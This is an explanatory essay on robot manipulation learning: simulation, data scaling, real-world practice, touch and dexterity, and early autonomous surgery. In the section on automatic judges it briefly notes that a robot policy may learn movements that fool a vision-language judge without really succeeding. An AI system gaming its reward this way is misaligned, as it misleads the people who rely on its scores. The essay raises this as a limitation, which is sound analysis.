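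RoboDojo can test whether a good result in simulation predicts a good one on real robots. It does not measure a gap between simulation and reality in the usual sense, because its simulated and real tasks are different. Both π0.5 and the human operators did better on the real tasks than in simulation. Among the ten policies that took both tests, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. π0.5 came first of the ten in both, but InternVLA-A1 rose from eighth in simulation to second on the real robots, and StarVLA-α fell from fourth to eighth. Simulation is therefore useful for rejecting weak policies but unreliable for choosing between similar ones.

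π0.7's 80% and π0.5's 12.8% can both be correct. π0.7 is a newer model, and its developers had far more data for the jobs they tested. The RoboDojo team deliberately chose difficult tasks and trained every policy itself on a fairly small set of demonstrations. Neither π0.7 nor Gemini Robotics 2.5 appears in the July results. Until someone tests the newest company models on tasks the companies did not choose, the published record supports a limited claim. A policy can be quite reliable at jobs its developers have prepared it for, and can sometimes extend those skills to a new room, robot or appliance, but its reliability drops quickly as conditions differ more from its training.

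Chen and colleagues' recordings of failures suggest one reason. In a key-insertion task, many policies that failed to line up the key made the inserting movement anyway. They had learned what usually comes next but not to check whether the previous step had worked. Demonstrations mostly show experts succeeding, so they contain few examples of how to recover.

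## Practice, data and simulation for robots

A robot could learn to recover from mistakes by making them, as AlphaZero did in self-play, but it can't practise as easily and its attempts aren't scored automatically. Developers can let a robot practise in a simulator, train it on recordings of people, or have it practise on real objects while someone scores its attempts.

### Practising in a simulator

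Thousands of simulated robots can practise at once, faster than real time and without damaging real objects. But a policy trained in a simulator learns the simulator's errors too. If simulated mugs are slightly less slippery than real ones, the robot will grip real mugs too loosely. Applying a skill learned in simulation to the physical world, known as sim-to-real transfer, works only if the policy can tolerate such differences.

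The usual method is domain randomization. Engineers vary the quantities they are unsure of, such as an object's weight, its friction and the delay in the robot's motors. If ξ is one setting of all these quantities and p is the distribution the engineers draw it from, training looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E_{ξ∼p} E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t) | ξ ]

The simulator no longer has to be exactly right, as long as the real world resembles something in the range.

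A wide range can force a policy to act for the worst case. Suppose two fingers hold a mug from opposite sides, and the mug weighs between 200 and 400 grams, with a friction coefficient μ between 0.3 and 0.8. Each finger has to press with a force of at least mg/(2μ), which is 1.2 newtons for the easiest mug to hold and 6.5 for the hardest. A policy that can't tell the mugs apart has to press with 6.5 newtons every time, which might crush a paper cup. With a memory of the last few moments, the policy can instead start gently and tighten its grip if the mug slips.

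OpenAI used this approach in 2019 to train a human-like robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. An ordinary algorithm chose which faces to turn, and a neural network learned only the finger movements. Training started in a single simulated setting, and software widened the range of simulated conditions whenever the network performed well enough in the current range. After the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice, the real hand succeeded in 60% of attempts on scrambles that needed 15 turns, but only 20% on the hardest scrambles. It could also work in a rubber glove or with two fingers tied together, although its training had included neither condition.

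Simulation has done more to teach robots to walk than to handle objects. In 2021 researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia simulated thousands of four-legged robots on one graphics chip and taught them to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. Developers now train many walking robots, including humanoids, in much the same way. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, says simulation works well for robots that walk, fly or do backflips, but calls it notoriously unreliable for handling objects. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025), he explains that handling depends on changing contacts between edges and surfaces, on tiny deformations, and on friction that varies with microscopic roughness. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

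Randomization can't fully solve this problem, because it varies the numbers in a simulator but doesn't add effects that the simulator leaves out. If the simulator treats a sponge as rigid, changing the sponge's weight or friction won't make it compress.

### Drone racing and table tennis

Some sports, such as drone racing, take place in the physical world but resemble games. In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich described Swift, a racing drone that had learned to fly in a simulator they had corrected with recordings of real flights. Swift raced three human champions around a course of seven gates, won 15 of 25 races and recorded the fastest time. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology, using a single camera, won a tournament in Abu Dhabi against human pilots, including former champions.

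Table tennis adds an opponent who looks for the robot's weaknesses. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot arm played 29 people and won 13 matches. It beat every beginner and just over half of the intermediate players, but lost to all the advanced ones. Sony AI's robot Ace did better in 2025, winning three of five matches against elite players but losing both matches against professionals.

| Condition | Drone racing (Swift) | Table tennis (DeepMind, 2024) |
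|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Lost, but flight is fairly easy to simulate | Lost, but so is a ball's flight and bounce |
| Automatic score | Kept: gates passed and time taken | Kept: where the ball lands |
| Cheap repeatable practice | Kept, in simulation | Mostly kept, in simulation with real ball data |
| Small fixed interface | Kept: position and speed in, thrust and turning out | Mostly kept: ball and arm positions in, arm movements out |
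| Closed, unchanging situations | Kept: one known course | Partly kept: one table, but new opponents |

These sports lack exact rules but meet most of the other conditions. Robots can therefore reach a high human level without such rules when a simulator is close enough to reality and engineers can correct it with real recordings. Swift still needed the course to look the same as it had in training, and unlike a human pilot, it had not learned to continue after a crash.

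Fast reactions also help, as they would in balancing a pencil, but they help less when a robot is clearing a table, where the main difficulty is the variety of objects.

### A 100,000-year data gap

Nobody has an equally good simulator for general handling of objects, so developers look for recorded data instead. Goldberg estimates that a person would need 100,000 years to read the text and view the images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of experience, which many robots and operators had collected in less than a year. At that rate, it would take about 100,000 years to match the model's training data.

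The first number is plausible even for text alone. Someone reading 240 words a minute nonstop would get through about 126 million words a year, or 12.6 trillion in 100,000 years. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The waiting time is much less certain, because it assumes that collection never speeds up. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist said it was adding more than 10,000 hours of recordings a week, or about 59 years of experience every year. At that rate, the gap would take about 1,700 years to close. If the rate doubled every year, it would take about 11 years, but nobody knows whether the rate can keep doubling. Both estimates also assume that an hour of robot experience is worth an hour of reading and that a robot needs as many hours as a language model does.

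Goldberg thinks general-purpose robots will eventually learn from data, and he doesn't expect to wait 100,000 years for them either. He thinks companies should first use conventional engineering to make robots reliable at narrow jobs, so that the robots can collect data while the companies earn money from them. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort packages. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, and a human operator helps. In four years they sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years of data, or about seven seconds per package.

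Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, makes a similar case in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. If robots do valuable work, he says, the cost of collecting data is "basically negative", and deployed robots could eventually produce far more data than the internet holds. But a fleet mostly records tasks it can already do, and robots that sort packages provide little data about handling wet glasses. Hausman adds that homes may not be the best place to deploy robots yet, because they require so much generalization and raise safety and privacy concerns. The places where robots most need varied data may therefore be the last where fleets collect it.

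Others expect faster progress. According to The Robot Report, technology leaders including Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang believe humanoid robots will be able to do surgery, replace factory workers or serve as butlers within a few years.

### Learning from first-person video

Recordings of people handling objects could provide training data without any robots. Goldberg estimated that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but he doubted this approach because software can't recover precise finger movements from flat images. He didn't expect that to change in the foreseeable future.

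Later experiments suggest that imprecise movement data can still be useful. For *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 50,000 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. About 41,000 of those hours came from the internet, and software estimated the wrist positions in them. They trained a world action model on this material, then on 50 robot demonstrations for each of 50 simulated tasks. The table shows how often the model succeeded when the simulated scene differed from the demonstrations.

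| Human video used | New background | New background, clutter, lighting and table height |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 hours | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 hours | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 hours | 73.2% | 42.9% |

In scenes like those in the demonstrations, the model succeeded about 88% of the time with or without human video, so the video helped much more with generalizing to new conditions than with the demonstrated ones. Ma and colleagues reported the best checkpoint for each test, which makes every figure somewhat optimistic, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

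They fitted the success rate with a formula in which H is the number of hours:

success = a + b · log₁₀ H

In the hardest test, each tenfold increase in video added about 8 percentage points. If that continued, reaching 90% would take roughly a million times as much video, or about five million years of it. Adding more video of the same kind is therefore an inefficient way to make a robot reliable.

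Other changes improved the results more. A version that used the same 50,000 hours but added wrist cameras and trained longer on the demonstrations reached 68.9% on a similar test. Another version, which also learned from robot recordings and received pictures of the goal, reached 84.6%.

The variety of the data mattered as well as the amount. Ma and colleagues built two series of datasets that ended in the same 5,000-hour collection. In one series the smaller datasets already covered all 2,288 tasks, and in the other the number of tasks grew with the hours. Results improved faster in the second series, but mainly because they started lower, since both series ended with the same data. A hundred hours of data covering thousands of tasks seem to be more useful than a hundred hours covering 62 tasks.

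Training on human video even worked better than training on the same number of hours of robot recordings, once there were at least 500 hours of each. With a new background, the model succeeded 48.2% of the time after 1,000 hours of human video and 45.6% after 5,000 hours of recordings from real robots. Human video is also much cheaper to collect, so Goldberg's count, which includes only robot hours, probably overstates the data shortage.

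The benefit carried over to a real two-armed robot that stacked paper cups, folded towels, put things in a drawer and tidied a desk. When the researchers changed the tablecloth or the lighting, the robot succeeded in 27 of 40 trials when its training included human video and in one of 40 when it did not. But each task required 50 robot demonstrations. In a separate test of 20 real tasks without demonstrations, adding about 46,000 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised the average success rate only from 20.0% to 30.5%.

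### Wearable recorders

Generalist avoids having to guess hand movements from video. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes its "data hands", wearable pincers that record small movements and images while a person works. In *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, Generalist reported in November 2025 that it had collected 270,000 hours of handling data. It fitted the model's error in predicting the next movement, after further training on a task, with a power law:

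L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the number of recordings, and D_c and α are constants that depend on the task. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times as much data would reduce the error by about 21%, and about a thousand times as much would halve it. Models with one billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while those with six or seven billion kept improving. In blind comparisons on real robots, more pretraining also led to higher success rates.

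In April 2026 Generalist presented GEN-1. It trained the base model on more than half a million hours of recordings, with no robot data, and then adapted it to each job with about one hour of data from the robot.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Generalist calls this "mastery of simple physical tasks". The mastery is of particular tasks, not a domain, because the company chose the tasks and trained on each one, and it says that some tasks it tried didn't reach 99%. GEN-1 also had better training methods than GEN-0 and learned from its own attempts, so the improvement isn't due only to the extra hours.

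Long runs without a failure are good evidence of reliability, but they can mislead. GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row. A robot that failed on 3% of shirts would have about a 7% chance of matching that in any one run, and a company can choose which run to show. GEN-1 also packed 1,800 blocks in a row, which is much stronger evidence, though for an easier job.

Large-scale pretraining can also reduce how much data a robot needs for a new task. According to Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, a robot given a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar. Its network's parameters did not change. After brief training on five minutes of data per task, the average rose to 83%. A demonstration from a simulator could also prompt the real robot, even though the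 model had never trained on simulated data.

This is the kind of learning speed that Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure, and it is a clear advance on collecting hundreds of hours per task. The tasks were simple, though, and Generalist ran all the tests itself.

Kairos 3.2, a world action model pretrained on first-person video, reportedly gained more from scale. Le Fil Robotique's *Kairos 3.2* (2026) reports that increasing the video from 50,000 to 200,000 hours raised the model's success rate on real robots, after a few demonstrations, from 46.4% to 75.0%. The article is an AI-written summary that nobody checked before publication, and it gives neither the tasks nor the number of trials. The gain is also surprisingly large. Under Ma and colleagues' formula, it equals about 48 points for every tenfold increase in video, around five times what they found with new backgrounds, although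 the tests are too different for a direct comparison. The June paper on an earlier version, *Kairos* (2026), had left closed-loop tests on real robots to future work. Until other researchers repeat the result, it is only weak evidence that returns to scale are this high.

### A young child's waking hours

Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he uses the figure to argue that children take in more information through their eyes than a language model gets from text. The figure is also a useful comparison for robots.

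| Source of experience | Hours | Equivalent in four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| A four-year-old | 16,000 | 1 |
| Open-HumanWAM | 50,000 | 3 |
| Kairos 3.2 | 200,000 | 13 |
| GEN-1 | More than 500,000 | More than 31 |
| Goldberg's 100,000 years | About 876 million | About 55,000 |

A four-year-old can carry most of the things on a breakfast table to the sink, including things the child has never seen. So not every learner needs 100,000 years of experience. Hours alone don't explain what robots lack either, since GEN-1 had 31 times as many as the child. Evolution gave the child a brain suited to learning about objects. The child also spent those hours acting with one body, feeling the results and deciding what to try next.

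Video of someone else contains much less of this, since it doesn't record the person's exact movements or how hard their fingers pressed. Ma and colleagues measured part of the loss by training models on the same 1,000 hours of video with and without recorded hand movements. With movements for about half of the video, the model succeeded 34.8% of the time against a new background, compared with 13.0% for video alone. More training on video alone hardly helped. As with DreamDojo, the model learned more when it had some information about what the person did.

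Recorded movements are not enough for fine handling. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the robot data fixed and increased the human data from about 18 hours to 1,850. The models' errors in predicting how far a robot's wrist should move fell by 10% to 20%, but their predictions of wrist rotation and fingertip position did not consistently improve. Yuan and colleagues suspect that errors in the estimated hand positions hide such small movements, and that human and robot hands need different adjustments once they touch an object.

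With the hundredfold increase in human data, success in a simulated kitchen rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for a VLA and from 39.6% to 45.4% for a world action model. With 240 trials each, either difference could be due to chance, though both are in the same direction. Goldberg therefore seems to have been too pessimistic about learning broad movements from video, but his warning about fingers still holds.

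### Practising on real robots

Unlike video, a robot's own attempts record the commands it sent as well as what followed. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence used such attempts to train a vision-language-action model (VLA) by reinforcement learning with π*0.6, a method for improving the success rate and speed of its policies on real tasks.

The robot tries a task many times, and a person sometimes takes over to correct it. Each step costs one point, and a failed attempt incurs a large penalty at the end. A second network learns to estimate the total V still to come, so for an attempt that is going well, V is roughly minus the number of steps remaining. The advantage of a stretch of n steps is then

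A = −n + V(o_{t+n}) − V(o_t)

Suppose the network estimates that a robot is 40 steps from putting a glass away. Ten steps later, it estimates that 25 remain. The advantage is −10 − 25 + 40 = 5, so the robot has progressed faster than expected. If the robot instead fumbles the glass and the estimate rises to 45, the advantage is −15. The policy trains on both stretches, each labeled good or bad, and in use it always receives the "good" label. A failed attempt can therefore contain useful examples.

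People judged whether each attempt had succeeded, stepped in when the robot got stuck, and reset the scene for the next attempt. Chess software does the equivalent in a fraction of a second. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence reported a method that speeds up precise tasks with only a few hours of data. It extracts a compact signal from the vision-language-action model (VLA) that a reinforcement learner can use while the robot practises. The robot learns more from each hour of practice, but a person or a program still has to score the attempts.

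A vision-language model could replace the human judge, but its mistakes matter most while the robot still fails most of its attempts. Suppose the model recognises 90% of successes and wrongly approves 10% of failures. If the robot succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts, the model will approve, on average, 4.5 successes and 9.5 failures, so the robot will learn mostly from bad examples. If the robot succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts, the model will approve 81 successes and only one failure. Automatic judges are therefore better suited to improving a skill the robot already has than to teaching it a new one. A robot that practises against the same judge for long enough may still find movements that look successful but are not, just as the Sokoban learners found ways to push boxes that the original game forbids.

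Resetting a scene between attempts is harder to automate in a home than in a warehouse or factory. A conveyor belt brings a sorting robot its next package, and a factory can supply identical parts all day. In a kitchen, a robot could practise both clearing the table and setting it again, but it can't undo a spill. Practice is therefore easier to automate for repetitive work, where a robot also has the least need to generalize.

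### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI is reaching the limits of what it can learn by imitating people, because high-quality human data is running out and AI can't discover things no person knows through imitation. They want agents to learn over long periods from their own actions, with rewards based on what those actions cause in the world instead of how a person judges them beforehand.

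Robots provide some support for this. GEN-1 folded a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models, and Generalist says learning from experience made it faster than the human demonstrations. But GEN-1 was first trained on half a million hours of data from people at work. Unlike AlphaZero, which needed no human examples, the robots that handle varied objects well have so far all started with a great many.

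Sutton is much more critical of synthetic data, which is generated by a program. In the Sequoia Capital interview he calls relying on it "a big mistake", because a small program can produce only a small world. He says a simulation will get the friction and wear in a robot's motors wrong and can't reveal what is going on in another person's mind. Khurram Javed adds that human experts have to decide which synthetic data are good. To train a drone on synthetic data to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, engineers would first have to work out the physics, whereas a real drone could learn from its own flights.

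The interviewer objected that several self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation and then adapted their systems to real roads. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had built those simulators and kept fixing them when they didn't match reality. He asked whether problems are worth solving only if someone can hire such a team.

Swift is a good test of this disagreement. It learned to race in a simulator even though real motors and air are complex, so Sutton's claim that you "can't get synthetic data on anything" is too strong. But people built that simulator for one kind of drone and used real flights to correct it, as Javed would expect. His objection is mainly about the effort of doing this for every task, and it applies more to an open household than to a race course.

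Javed still sees a role for simulation, but he wants agents to learn their own simulators from experience so that they can correct them whenever a prediction fails. World models such as V-JEPA 2 and DreamDojo partly meet this goal, since they learn from recordings instead of hand-written physics, but their developers choose the recordings and decide when to train again. A household robot of the kind Javed wants would notice that a new dish soap had made the plates more slippery, and would update its model before picking up the next plate.

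## Touch, dexterity and the limits of robot bodies

A household robot can learn that a new dish soap makes plates slippery only if it can detect when a plate is slipping. People feel this with their fingertips, but many of the best robot policies have to rely on camera images. The rules of chess fix what a player can observe and do, whereas a robot is limited in both by its body. It may therefore fail at a task because of its fingers or sensors, even if it has learned everything it needs to know.

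### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is evolutionary. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) explains that our ancestors rarely had to calculate integrals but faced physical challenges every day, so our brains are very good at handling objects. We notice the effort of doing mathematics but not of picking up a cup, so we misjudge which is harder for a machine.

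Moravec's comparison with a one-year-old is now mostly out of date. Checkers is still easy for computers to play, but they can also recognise faces and objects, and robots trained in simulation walk much better than a one-year-old does. The paradox holds best for skilled use of the hands, such as writing with a pencil, which language models can't do even though they can solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level.

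Evolution explains why people find such tasks easy, but not why machines learned to recognise faces before they learned to use keys, since eyesight is ancient too. Physical Intelligence also points to a lack of data. People have put billions of photographs online, but nobody writes down how to move an arm to scrub a greasy pan, because people already know how and can't put it into words.

### A key and a lock

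Handling objects is also hard because forces change abruptly on contact. Suppose a robot pushes a key toward a lock but misses the slot, so the tip hits the metal face. Let x be how far past the face the robot tries to move the tip. If the arm and fingers give way like a spring of stiffness k, the force is

F = 0 if x ≤ 0

F = kx if x > 0

With rigid metal fingers, the contact stiffness k might be 50 newtons per millimetre. A robot that stops a millimetre short of an object exerts no force on it, while one that tries to go a millimetre too far presses with 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag of potatoes. The two look almost the same on camera.

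The robot now has to slide the tip sideways to find the slot. Friction is usually higher before an object starts to move than afterwards, so the key sticks and then jumps. If N is the force pressing the key against the lock, μ_s and μ_k are the friction coefficients at rest and in motion, and k_s is the sideways stiffness of the grip, the key jumps about

d = 2(μ_s − μ_k)N / k_s

If the coefficient of friction is 0.4 at rest and 0.3 while sliding, a key pressed with a force of 10 newtons and held with a sideways stiffness of 2 newtons per millimetre jumps 1 millimetre when it starts to slide. That is more than the spare room in most keyholes, so the key may skip past the slot. Pressing with only 2 newtons shortens the jump to 0.2 millimetres, but the robot then has to sense how hard it is pressing.

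Once a key is in a lock, the fingers cover one end and the lock hides the other. If the key won't turn, it may be the wrong key or it may not be all the way in. A person can often feel the difference, but a camera shows a stationary hand in both cases.

### Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, thinks the makers of humanoid robots are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he criticises Figure and Tesla for trying to teach robots manual skills from video of people at work. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to replace people in manual jobs within decades.

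Proponents of learning from video point to speech recognition, image labelling and language models, where learning from huge amounts of data worked better than hand-written rules. Brooks replies that in each case engineers first put the data into a suitable form. Speech systems use methods from telephone engineering that preserve what a listener needs, image networks keep neighbouring pixels together and look for the same patterns across the image, and language models break text into words and parts of words. People have long been able to record and transmit sound, pictures and writing, but they have no comparable way to record a touch and replay it to someone else.

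A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some of them detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Brooks also describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with numb fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

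She did light the match, however, so the videos show that touch makes the task much easier, not that it is necessary. She had also learned to use matches when she had feeling in her fingers, while a robot could learn to rely on sight from the start.

A reader of the essay mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires, and that without touch she couldn't pull the right object out of a bag she can't see into. The bag is a better example than the match because a camera outside it can't show what the fingers are touching.

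Another reader pointed out that sceptics once said machines could not learn language from text alone, because words refer to things outside the text. Brooks admits that the success of language models surprised him too. But the comparison is imperfect, because language models are trained on the same kind of data they produce, while a robot has to produce forces, which video shows only indirectly. Yuan and colleagues found that human video did not reliably improve predictions of fingertip positions, which fits Brooks's argument.

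Brooks has a commercial interest in the question because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment. His claim is also narrower than his title suggests. In a reply to a reader, he says he is arguing against relying on ordinary cameras alone and has no objection to robots that use other kinds of sensor.

### What robots can do without touch

Brooks cited fifteen household challenges as examples of dexterity that any eight-year-old has and robots lack. His colleague Benjie Holson had published them that month in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, with bronze, silver and gold medals for tasks such as folding an inside-out T-shirt, making a peanut butter sandwich and using a key. A robot had to work autonomously and could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. He estimated from videos that robots could place things to within about 1 to 3 centimetres,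 which is good enough for folding towels but not for unlocking doors.

Three months later, Physical Intelligence had done most of them. It trained its π0.6 model further on each task, usually with less than nine hours of data. Its robots opened a self-closing door and went through it, used a key, and washed a greasy pan, which were all gold-medal tasks. They also spread peanut butter and turned a sock inside out. On average, the policies succeeded 52% of the time and completed 72% of the steps. The company didn't report how many trials it ran. A model without earlier robot training never succeeded and averaged 9% progress.

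The robots had no force sensors. In *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson told Scientific American that he had expected the key and peanut butter tasks to require them, and had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. A wrist camera can show the rubber on the fingers bending or a knife squashing the bread, and the robot's control policy can learn to judge force from those images.

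According to the spring formula, a camera that can detect a bend of 0.25 millimetres should be able to detect a force of 0.5 newtons on rubber fingertips with a stiffness of 2 newtons per millimetre. With the stiff metal fingers, it would take 12.5 newtons to produce the same bend. Soft fingers make smaller forces visible, but they also let the key shift in the grip. The camera still needs a clear view of the bend, so this method would not help the robot find a key at the bottom of a bag.

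These results weaken Brooks's case but don't refute it. They show that robots can do some tasks that seemed to require touch, but 52% is far below what an eight-year-old would manage. Physical Intelligence also trained its policies on recordings of people controlling robots, which include the robots' motor commands, so the results don't show that video of human hands would be enough. Holson warns that a policy might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock.

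Robots can also learn from touch with few or no pictures. In 2023 researchers, including a team at the University of California, San Diego, trained a robot hand to turn objects in its fingers without a camera. Its sensors registered only whether they were touching something. Turning objects this way is a much narrower skill than using a key, but it shows that a robot can benefit from touch with far fewer than 17,000 receptors.

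Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are trying to address the shortage of touch recordings. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres away, and the robot's fingers move with theirs. Touch sensors on the robot hand record the contact, and the person feels resistance at the joints. Brooks considers this a step beyond visual data, but still far from capturing everything people feel. Researchers could test his argument directly by training the same policy with and without touch data and comparing the two versions on the same tasks.

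### The teleoperation test

If a robot fails at a task that a skilled person can do by controlling the same robot remotely, the body is good enough and the policy is at fault. The person should see only what the robot's cameras show and feel only what its sensors measure, because otherwise they have information that the policy lacks.

The test is less informative when the person operating the robot fails, because the cause could be an inadequate body or slow, awkward remote controls. Success can also mislead, because operators draw on a lifetime of experience with their own hands, much of it gained through touch. A robot might need touch to learn a task even if it doesn't need touch to perform it.

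| Task | Skilled operator | Policy | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo's tasks on real robots | 100% | 12.8% | The policy |
| RoboDojo's simulated precision tasks | 64.0% | 12.0% | Mostly the policy |
| Folding shirts with unfamiliar UR5e arms | 80.6% | 80% | The body, the controls or practice |
| Hanging a dress shirt with an inside-out sleeve | Physically impossible, the company believes | Not attempted | The body |

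The comparison should also include people using their own hands. Most adults, for example, would fold a shirt better than both the policy and the operators.

Physical Intelligence couldn't attempt the dress shirt task because its robot's gripper was too wide for the sleeve. The robot also couldn't peel an orange with the gripper alone. It succeeded with a metal tool, but Holson's rules did not allow one. More training would not have solved either problem. But the robot's hardware was capable of every task the company taught by demonstration, because a person had already done the task with the same robot while recording the data.

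Remote operators also help robots at work. In an account published by Physical Intelligence in February 2026, a company that uses Physical Intelligence's models says that better policies have meant less fatigue for its "remote intervention team". When a remote operator finishes a job using the robot's own arms, that shows the robot's body was capable of it.

The most demanding example so far comes from surgery. In July 2026, researchers at the University of California, San Diego reported that humanoid robots, remotely controlled by a surgeon, had performed two operations on live, anaesthetised pigs. Philenews' *Το ΑΙ μπήκε στο χειρουργείο* reports that both were gallbladder removals, one by a robot working with a surgeon at the table and the other by two robots together. The only complication was a small bleed, though the robots responded with slight delays and needed recalibrating during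 surgery. The robots were commercial models with three-fingered hands and cost $20,000 each, according to Geo News' *Humanoid robots perform historic live surgery for first time ever* (2026). A fairly cheap body can do delicate work when an expert controls it.

### Hands that wear out and robots that fall

A robot body that completes a task once may still be unsuitable for daily use. Brooks says nobody has made jointed robot fingers with enough strength, durability and working life for industrial jobs. Most industrial robot hands still use either two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s, or suction cups.

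Legs add a safety problem. A robot twice as large in every direction has eight times the mass. Its centre of gravity also falls twice as far when it topples, so the fall releases about 16 times as much energy. Small humanoids can therefore seem safe while full-sized ones are dangerous, and Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-sized walking robot. The San Diego team tethered its robots so that they couldn't fall on the pigs.

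A better policy can make falls rarer, but a legged robot that loses power will still fall over. Holson prefers arms on a wheeled base for this reason. Such a robot would be safer in most kitchens, although it would have trouble with stairs.

### Autonomous surgery on animals

Surgery requires precise contact with soft, slippery tissue, and a surgeon can't undo a wrong cut. Surgeons in the United States already use robots in almost a quarter of operations, but they control every movement, according to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025). Robot bodies therefore pass the teleoperation test for many operations, though human assistants are also at the table.

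In 2022 a robot called STAR performed what New Atlas describes as the first autonomous robot surgery on a live animal, a keyhole operation on a pig's intestine. STAR relied on planning software that engineers had written and on markers to help it follow the tissue. Ji Woong Kim and colleagues then built SRT-H, which learned from examples of surgeons operating on pig cadavers. One part of SRT-H produces instructions in words, including corrections when something goes wrong, and another part turns them into movements.

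*SRT-H* (2025) reports that a robot succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders it was tested on, outside a living body. The robot had to complete 17 tasks, including finding ducts and arteries, clipping them and cutting them with scissors. According to The Robot Report, it was slower than a human surgeon, but its results were comparable with an expert's. But it did only part of a gallbladder removal, and the tissue was not bleeding or moving with an animal's breath. Eight successes are also too few to show high reliability, since a robot with a true success rate of 69% would still succeed eight times in a row about 5% of the time.

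In a later experiment on live animals, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of removing the appendix from four rabbits. They trained a policy on these recordings and tested it on four other rabbits. It completed three of the operations, controlling two robot arms from the first approach to the final cut, which it made by passing an electric current through the tissue. In the fourth, safety software stopped one of the arms before the policy could act, and a surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

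The surgeon placed the instruments, supervised the robot, and pressed a key to indicate which of four phases the operation was in, which the policy took as input. Yee and colleagues, who do not claim full autonomy, had trained software to recognise the phase from video, but with the camera they used in the live operations, its output matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time.

Their preliminary tests also show how little error surgery allows. In one version of the data, the depth readings lagged behind the other sensor readings by about a third of a second, which typically made them wrong by 2.7 millimetres. In simulation, the policy trained on these data safely lifted the appendix in 3 of 16 attempts, compared with 13 of 16 after the researchers corrected the timing. Yet the policy trained on the mistimed data was slightly better at predicting the surgeon's recorded movements.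 How closely a policy imitates a surgeon is therefore a poor guide to whether it will succeed when it controls the instruments itself.

In the live operations, the policy never pushed an instrument more than 0.84 millimetres off its pivot point in the rabbit's abdominal wall. The safety limit was 5 millimetres, and every reading above it that day came while a person was controlling the robot. But the policy controlled the arms for only about 66 seconds in the three completed operations, and it started each time from a position the surgeon had set, so these readings don't show that it was safer than a surgeon.

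Rob Bensinger's example in his MIRI essay was open-heart surgery, performed with a high success rate in a "messy non-standardized ordinary surgical environment". The rabbit operations took 15 to 34 seconds and had four phases in a fixed order. Open-heart surgery takes hours, and the surgeon may have to deal with unexpected bleeding or scar tissue from an earlier operation. Ordinary operating rooms also differ in their equipment, and changing the camera made the rabbit system lose track of the phase. Work on open surgery is at an even earlier stage. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026), which describes itself as the first systematic evaluation of its kind, tests only whether a robot can manage the thread while a surgeon sews.

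Bensinger expects general reasoners to arrive before narrow systems that can operate on a human heart. So far, progress in autonomous surgery has come from narrow systems. When Yee and colleagues compared designs in simulation, their small specialised policy got as far as closing its instrument on the tissue in 13 of 16 attempts, while a larger model trained on data from many medical robots never did. But a system that can remove a rabbit's appendix with a surgeon's help is still very far from one that could operate on a human heart, so its success is weak evidence about which kind of AI will do that first.

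## Rare events and the case of self-driving cars

Autonomous surgery has so far involved only a handful of live animals, too few to measure how often it goes wrong. Driverless cars have covered hundreds of millions of miles on public streets, which makes driving the best-measured attempt to master an open physical task. A large enough fleet would eventually encounter every situation on the road if the set of possible situations were fixed. If new situations keep arising, researchers can at least use the driving record to measure how much harm they cause.

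### The operational design domain

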